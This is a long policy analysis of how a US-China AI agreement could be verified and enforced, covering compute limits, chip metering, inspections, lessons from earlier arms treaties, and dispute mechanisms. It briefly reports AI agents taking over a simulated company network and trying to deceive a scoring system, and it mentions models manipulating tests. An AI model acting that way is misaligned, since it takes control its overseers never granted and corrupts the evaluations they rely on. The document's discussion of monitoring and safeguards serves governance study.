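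Inspectors could enforce the limit on communication without seeing anyone's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers are learning to train models with much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, but the limit may soon become less effective as these methods improve.

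A more thorough approach is to check the operator's records. The operator logs what its chips do and saves copies of the model during training. Verifiers repeat a random sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done.

The comparison has to be very accurate to enforce a low limit. In 90 days, 10,000 chips could perform about 3.1×10²⁵ useful operations. If verifiers can account for 95 per cent of these, the remaining 1.6×10²⁴ or so are enough for a run above the lowest proposed limit. To rule out such a run, verifiers would need to account for about 97 per cent of the operations, or 99.7 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the 10,000-chip site could not exceed it in 90 days, even if verifiers could account for none of its work.

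Verifiers also need a reason to believe the logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data passing in and out of a cluster, so that verifiers could later compare it with the operator's claims. The design does not address undeclared clusters. Other engineers have proposed sensors to measure power use, which would help show that supposedly idle chips were idle.

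The most ambitious proposals would make the chip itself, or a tamper-resistant processor beside it, report what the chip has done. Ansari graded 20 hardware-based methods by readiness and found that the methods treaties would need most are the least mature. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a government trying to falsify them. Existing security features also can't verify work spread over many chips, as all frontier training is. Ansari cites estimates that reliable on-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. On those estimates, a programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

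### Where three major reports agree

Besides Scher and Thiergart, two large research teams have surveyed these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) examines which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

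| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works now** | Visits to data centres | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with unclear effectiveness | Agreements to pool resources; agreements to share knowledge or chips, within political limits |
| **Needs research** | Most other methods | Chip features, network taps and sensors | Rules on what data centres compute |
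| **Time needed** | Years for most; under two years to design and test one add-on processor | No overall estimate | Five years |
| **Hardest problem** | Classifying a chip's work when its owner wants to deceive | Chips from suppliers that one side does not trust | AI in weapons |

The three teams agree that access and people are the best tools available today, and that the technical methods need years of work. Their consensus is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams overlap. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one on six layers.

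Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about timing, even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly. Their estimate of five years is shorter than Ansari's mainly because their plan does not require waiting for new chips. States would install special-purpose checking equipment in existing data centres and build one data centre, verified by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive records without exposing them.

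The five years start only when someone begins a serious effort. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip methods since an assessment published in 2024. In December 2026, David found that the tools were still not ready to use.

Baker and colleagues think that any one of their verification layers could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several would cover one another's weaknesses. If each of the three layers that rely on people had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 78 per cent. But a small and loyal team could evade all three, which is the best reason to develop the technical layers too.

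The reports are least encouraging about verifying the only specific commitment that American officials say Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen, which is that humans will always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of effort, because no army wants foreigners examining its weapons. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes inspecting only the part of a drone that fires its weapons, to see whether an AI system could order it to fire, and using digital fingerprints of the code and other methods to detect later changes. Inspecting only that part would expose less, but each side would still have to let the other examine software in its weapons.

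### A draft treaty with the details filled in

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows what a strict agreement would require. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement together, and a technical body would run it day to day.

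The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. It limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. For permitted runs above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

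Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. States have 120 days to find these chips and submit a register, which they then update at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The limit of 16 is meant to make cheating with undeclared chips too slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum speed, which is more optimistic than the assumptions used above.

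The register alone would give little protection, because a declared site with 10,000 chips could complete about thirty forbidden runs between two updates. So the draft also requires continuous checks at every declared site by inspectors, cameras, sensors or the chips themselves.

Finding undeclared sites is the weakest part of the design. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, yet their rule covers clusters as small as 17. Their draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly enough to power 100 H100s. So 20 inspections would help only if intelligence agencies already knew where to look.

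The procedure also has a flaw. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was in the building.

### What 33 earlier treaties did

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, have compared how earlier treaties handled such choices. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

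In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as two-state treaties did. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals.

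All ten clauses that protected national intelligence-gathering from interference, and all seven that prohibited concealment from it, were in treaties between two states. The MIRI draft would be new in including both kinds of clause in a treaty open to every country. It would also combine the two models of inspection, with American and Chinese officials checking each other and a technical body coordinating checks everywhere.

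Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new institution that would continuously monitor power, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an on-site challenge inspection. They say states have tended not to demand these inspections when the suspected state had a powerful patron. An automatic trigger would also remove the veto in the MIRI draft, which may make it unwelcome to both Washington and Beijing.

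These figures show which mechanisms negotiators chose, regardless of whether a mechanism caught a violator or was ever used. The researchers also point to two problems that older treaties largely avoided. One is pay, since international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The other is that AI inspectors would need to revise their procedures continually, whereas the inspection procedures written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work.

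### When assurance gives away secrets

States need transparency to trust an agreement, but the access that lets inspectors confirm compliance may also expose weaknesses that an enemy could use in a later war. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building.

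Checking a frontier data centre for compliance could also expose sensitive information. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models.

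Many people expect technology to let states verify more while intruding less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, suggests that verification could make more cooperation possible between the two countries. Daley accepts that better tools detect more, but argues that they can still make agreement less likely, because software that finds a forbidden run in a set of records also finds everything else in them.

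Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, as an invented example shows. Suppose each data centre reports its activity several times a month. The United States needs at least 40 reports to be confident that China is complying, and China will accept at most 60 because it fears that more would reveal too much. They can agree on any number from 40 to 60. Then analysis software improves. The United States now needs only 30 reports, but China will accept only 25, because 25 now reveal as much about its data centres as 60 did before. No number satisfies both governments any more.

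If China's ceiling had fallen only to 50, the range would have stayed 20 reports wide, so the outcome Daley warns about is possible but not inevitable. But a cautious government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored records in ten years, which lowers its ceiling. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the doubt this leaves gives opponents at home a reason to demand stricter verification, and that demand increases the fear of spying.

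Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. In the invented example, a sealed device could examine all 60 reports and release only a monthly "yes" or "no". The inspected state could audit the device, as it could at a secure test site.

This seems the right aim, but nobody has shown that it works at scale. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, none of which involved a hostile government with other sources of information. No filter can stop an intelligence agency from combining a monthly "yes" with satellite images and job advertisements. Both sides must also be able to check that the sealed device has no hidden functions, whoever builds it.

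The MIRI draft, by contrast, would have its technical body pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. That is more reasonable under a ban than in a race, because a company's training methods are worth less when nobody may use them on a larger scale. But military and intelligence secrets would keep their value. The draft allows special procedures at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that these could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

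### What counting chips would miss

A limit on training compute is useful only while compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP in a year and 1.1×10²⁵ in two. Training time on 10,000 chips would fall from 289 days to 96 after one year and 32 after two.

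To keep covering the same abilities, negotiators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites become indistinguishable from ordinary buildings. Monitoring chip production and declared sites gets more expensive as the limit falls but remains possible. Their result also explains why the MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms. That restriction is far harder to verify than a chip count, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do the research.

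Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. They can train an existing model a little further, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model work longer on each problem. Daley thinks training compute is a defensible early warning for now, but not a permanent measure of capability.

Gains from running models longer are especially hard for inspectors to check. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they could accept this weakness because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Amodei's proposed waiting period assumes instead that new models may soon speed up work on their successors. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network, it used $168 worth of computing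 in a typical run, far too little to show up in any national chip account.

Duties to maintain safeguards are even harder to verify by counting chips. A state could prove that all its 100,000 declared chips were in the right building and that none had taken part in a forbidden run, but a rival still wouldn't know whether the company had switched off its misuse filters, whether its monitors caught misbehaving agents or whether its shutdown mechanism worked. More generally, Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on the number of operations a model uses or on its test score, does not establish that the rule reduces the danger it was written for.

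It could become possible to verify some safeguard duties. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas inside chips that would run only code both sides had approved. A state could use them to show that the model it tested is the one it released, without handing over the model's files. However, a determined government may be able to defeat the security of existing chips, and even a genuine result is of little use if the test is poor. In its *Summary*, a plain-language version of their report from March 2026, MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

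A state would need people inside the other country's companies to check the remaining duties. Scher and colleagues propose placing American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations to enforce the research ban. Auditors with that access could also test filters, monitors and shutdown drills, but they would work for a rival government inside the companies whose secrets it most wants.

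## Who decides whether the conditions are met, and what follows if they are not?

Suppose an American auditor inside a Chinese company finds that somebody has switched off the misuse filters. The company says this was for maintenance, and the Chinese government accuses the auditor of spying. The two governments then need to settle what happened and what to do about it, and they could draw on past treaties for five ways of doing so.

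| Who decides | How a finding becomes official | How an accused state can escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Each state for itself** | It doesn't; every government acts on its own reading | Deny the charge and make one in return |
| **A joint commission** | All sides agree on it | Refuse to agree |
| **A council** | Enough members vote for it | Rely on allies, or on nobody wanting to accuse it |
| **A technical secretariat** | Expert staff publish it | Ignore the staff or get their director dismissed |
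| **An automatic trigger** | An agreed event sets off an agreed result | Falsify the reading or reject the result |

### Five years of argument about a missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed some tests from fixed launchers on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* gives the American account of how Russia exploited this exception. Russia flew a missile called the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might have looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

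Inspectors could not examine the missile because the INF Treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001 (Brookings, *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*). The parties' joint commission met about the missile in November 2016, without progress, and again in December 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The United States had first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 but did not publicly name the missile until November 2017 (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). A year later, Russia publicly admitted that the missile existed, but maintained that it was legal and accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn about its design (The Drive, *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*, 2018).

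In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile to foreign officers. The United States did not attend, because a static display doesn't show how far a missile can fly. It left the treaty that August. According to US government dates given in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, Russia finished flight-testing the missile in 2015 and had several battalions in the field by the end of 2018. By those dates, Russia completed testing and began deployment while the two governments were still arguing.

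Joint commissions work better when both sides want the treaty to survive. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained to one such commission that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. But a commission can't find against a member without that member's consent, and when it deadlocks, each state again judges for itself.

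Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, could run into the same difficulty. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what it was doing, with no single global regulator. That avoids a fight over who runs the regulator, but leaves open what happens when one government concludes that a second is regulating badly and the second disagrees.

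### An inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though inspectors concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Members sent fact-finding missions instead. A government that requests a challenge inspection risks a diplomatic quarrel, a counter-demand and, if inspectors find nothing, publicly clearing the state it suspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these risks grow when the suspect has a protector like Russia. So even a very permissive voting rule can fail if no government is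 willing to make an accusation.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to a book by MIRI's leaders, would make AI inspections harder to obtain than chemical ones, because a majority of a 15-member council would have to vote *for* each inspection. Inspections would be even harder to obtain under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory.

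A technical secretariat could start inquiries without waiting for a government to complain, but its staff need protection from the governments they examine. In April 2002, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss the head of its secretariat, José Bustani. The United States, which had led the campaign to remove him, alleged mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have complicated the case for war. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but only after he had left the post.

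### Sanctions that return unless somebody stops them

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new UN sanctions, so the negotiators made the old ones return by default. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would "snap back" after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back.

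Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Snapback therefore worked as its designers intended, but it had two large defects. First, an automatic rule can settle the legal position, but other governments still have to enforce it, and Iran, Russia and China declared the result invalid. Second, the penalty was all or nothing. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States pulled out, but the Europeans waited six years to use snapback, partly because the only penalty they could be sure of would have ended the deal.

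States had also disagreed about who could use the mechanism. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, claiming that it still counted as a participant although it had left the agreement two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected.

### What to settle before the first dispute

An AI agreement should therefore list who can raise an alarm, and include more than governments. The supplement's draft lets any member complain and lets individuals report violations confidentially, with a promise of asylum if they need it. The list could also include embedded evaluators and the agency's own analysts. Whether to include companies is a harder question, since they may know the most about a competitor but could use complaints to slow it down.

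The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access to a suspicious site. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach agreement, a joint commission then had 7, and Iran had 3 more to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could settle the question, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision together. In 24 days, 100,000 chips could nearly finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

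Slow responses can also shorten the life of an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started such a programme when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 if it started after two years, even though the visible gap had not changed.

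In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival never answers is worth 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let *q* be the chance of that. Cheating doesn't pay if

**1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5**

so *q* must be at least 32 per cent. (That is enough to deter a calculating government, but a country that went by it would still have to accept that any cheat had a 68 per cent chance of success.) Monitors have to work harder to reach even 32 per cent as the time available shrinks. With Gan's assumed costs, the monitoring needed after about 19 months costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If a government takes a month to restart after a finding, the limit falls to about 15 months, and if it takes two, to 11. The payoffs are invented, so nobody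 should read these dates as forecasts. But in this example each month of hesitation takes about four months off the agreement.

The parties must also decide what happens to the model during the inquiry. Letting training continue might allow a violator to finish, and deleting the model would punish a state before anyone had shown wrongdoing. A freeze avoids both problems. The developer saves a copy, stops training it and does not use it to build other models, while customers keep any version already on sale. The draft's agency could pause a run until it considered it safe to proceed, with no time limit, and such a pause could be misused to hold up a competitor. A freeze over a suspected breach should therefore lapse after a few weeks unless there is a vote to extend it. For a model above an agreed danger threshold, the freeze could reasonably last until the developer produces the missing evidence.

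The consequences in the draft start with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions, and escalate to "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. It is hard to imagine the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons, keeping that promise after a strike on its own territory.

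Smaller penalties are more believable, and having several would avoid the Europeans' problem with Iran. A state that files its chip register late could face extra inspections, and one that refuses access could lose new chip deliveries. If a state completed a forbidden run, the other side could be allowed to match it. In Gan's model, racing is worth 1.0 to the wronged country and waiting only 0.6, which suggests that governments would carry out a threat to resume development. Resuming development would also restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent, so it should be the most severe penalty.

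Finally, somebody must be able to revise the thresholds quickly. The draft lets the agency's director change the compute limits at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless a majority of the council approves it. That speed suits AI, though the rule gives one official considerable power over a large industry. Allowing the director only to tighten limits in an emergency would prevent one obvious abuse.

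### A suspicious power reading under two rules

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips is supposed to be used for answering customers' questions, but its power use has been unusually steady for ten days. This could be a training run, which would take about 29 days to reach the limit, or a large batch of ordinary work.

Under a council like the draft's, a rival complains on day 10. The host government explains on day 15 that a customer has ordered a huge translation job. The rival is not satisfied, and the council takes two days to vote for an inspection. Inspectors enter on day 18, spend four days comparing the logs with samples of the work, and report on day 22. The council decides on day 24, five days before a forbidden run would finish. But the draft requires both governments to approve the inspection team, and if they argue for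 a week over who should be on it, the decision comes two days after the model is complete.

Suppose instead that ten days of such readings trigger an automatic suspension of the site. The chips stop on day 10, about a third of the way through a training run. Inspectors arrive the next day and finish on day 15. Nobody has to accuse anybody, and a week of argument about the inspectors would only keep the chips off longer.

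If the translation job was real, however, the operator has lost five days of computing, worth $24 million at $2 per chip per hour. With 200 sites of this size and a 1 per cent monthly chance of a false alarm at each, such a loss would occur about twice a month. Unless a common fund compensated operators, governments would probably push for a trigger too insensitive to ever go off.

The inspectors might also find that the chips were used for something that is neither a training run nor a service to customers, such as generating millions of practice problems, with solutions, to train a different model elsewhere. The negotiators may not have thought of this use. If a council decided whether the rule covered it, some members would vote with their allies. With an automatic trigger, people would still have to interpret the rule, but the chips would be off while they did. It would be reasonable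 to use the trigger for a short suspension and an inspection, which are reversible, and to leave penalties to a vote.

### Standards first or restraint first?

People who want an agreement disagree about whether governments should write the standards before anyone slows down. IFP, an American think tank, wants governments to set thresholds first. They would work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and companies would move resources away from that research only after crossing a threshold. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly advises the two governments to exchange information first and leave red lines until they have rebuilt some trust. This order avoids giving up benefits for a danger that may never appear.

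Relying on safety cases to decide when to pause may also be too slow. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still be wrong about the brakes. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so standards written now might allow whatever companies were already doing.

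Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries agree on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear. Acting on early signs is meant to allow for the time it takes to stop. The signs include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing. Neither side would have to trust the other or share its values, since neither gains from losing control of its own systems. The agreement would only have to make cheating risky and expensive enough that complying made more sense.

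But the signs have no numerical thresholds yet, and most of the informative ones are visible only inside companies. A foreign government can estimate how many chips a rival has, but not how much research the rival's models do unaided. In the Hugging Face incident, two months before Wagman's article appeared, agents had already tried to deceive a scoring system. Two governments that accepted the list could therefore have started by arguing about whether it was already time to slow down.

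China may also refuse any deal that keeps it in second place. Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* and conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. The threat would have to make refusing worse for Beijing than signing. Suppose Beijing values continuing the race at 100 and a mutual slowdown at 80. A certain trade loss of more than 20 would change its choice. If Beijing thinks there is only an even chance that Washington would follow through, the threatened loss has to exceed 40.

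Washington's resolve is the weak point, because China can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay, notes that China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and restricted their export in 2025. It adds that supply chains rerouted around earlier American tariffs. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupting trade has already reshaped American policy on chip exports. Pressure also has to continue after the signing, because a government that signed only to avoid a trade loss would still prefer to race and would cheat as soon as it thought it could get away with it.

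In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire also favours pressure, but through export controls combined with only a narrow dialogue, because he expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

The AI Futures Project's view, as Lifland sets it out, is that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder first step, in which companies would spend at most 15 per cent of their compute on making models more capable, starting in January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which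 AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, and say governments should use that time to negotiate something more durable.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. This concern is more troubling because Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

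Parrack (2026) offers a partial answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that America's main advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, and that a slowdown would not remove this advantage. In Gan's model, too, a leader six months ahead can stop completely for a year before the follower catches up, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes.

But if American companies pause while they are ahead, China has a reason to delay an agreement. If it can catch up during a year of talks, it has little to gain from signing in the first month. An early pause would be a better first step if it expired after a set period, such as six months, and American companies then resumed unless China had matched it.

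Governments could start building monitoring systems before they settle who decides whether the conditions are met and what follows if they are not. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a state needs largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. Governments that want to write standards first will need monitoring to find out when a threshold has been crossed, and those that want an early pause will need it to show that they have paused.

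### Who gets a seat, and what do members get in return?

The draft gives permanent council seats to the five permanent members of the Security Council and divides ten elected seats among the world's regions. Eight of the fifteen members could order an inspection in the United States or China even if both objected. This is fairer to countries that share the risk but have no frontier developers, though neither power has shown any sign of accepting it. Giving each a veto would make them more likely to join, but it would also make the council more likely to deadlock over inspecting the members that matter most.

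Basing seats on the United Nations also suits the AI industry poorly. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is not a UN member, and the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML, would have to win election to a seat. An agreement that depends on controlling the chip supply needs both to cooperate, whether or not they get a vote.

The draft's reward for joining is access to hardware. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, with the chips tracked, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. They would not get access to one another's models unless the owner agreed. The right to buy chips is of little use to a country that can't afford data centres. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman suggests a broader exchange, in which independent panels judge states and companies by results, and those that comply gain market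 access and cooperation. The countries with the largest markets would then have the most to offer and could make exceptions for friendly countries, as exporters did for India.

The ozone treaty offered poorer countries more. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, but from 1990 they also ran a fund that paid for poorer members to switch to substitutes. The fund began at $160 million for three years and was to grow to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI fund could pay for local testing, trained inspectors and time on shared computers, so that governments would benefit from meeting the conditions.
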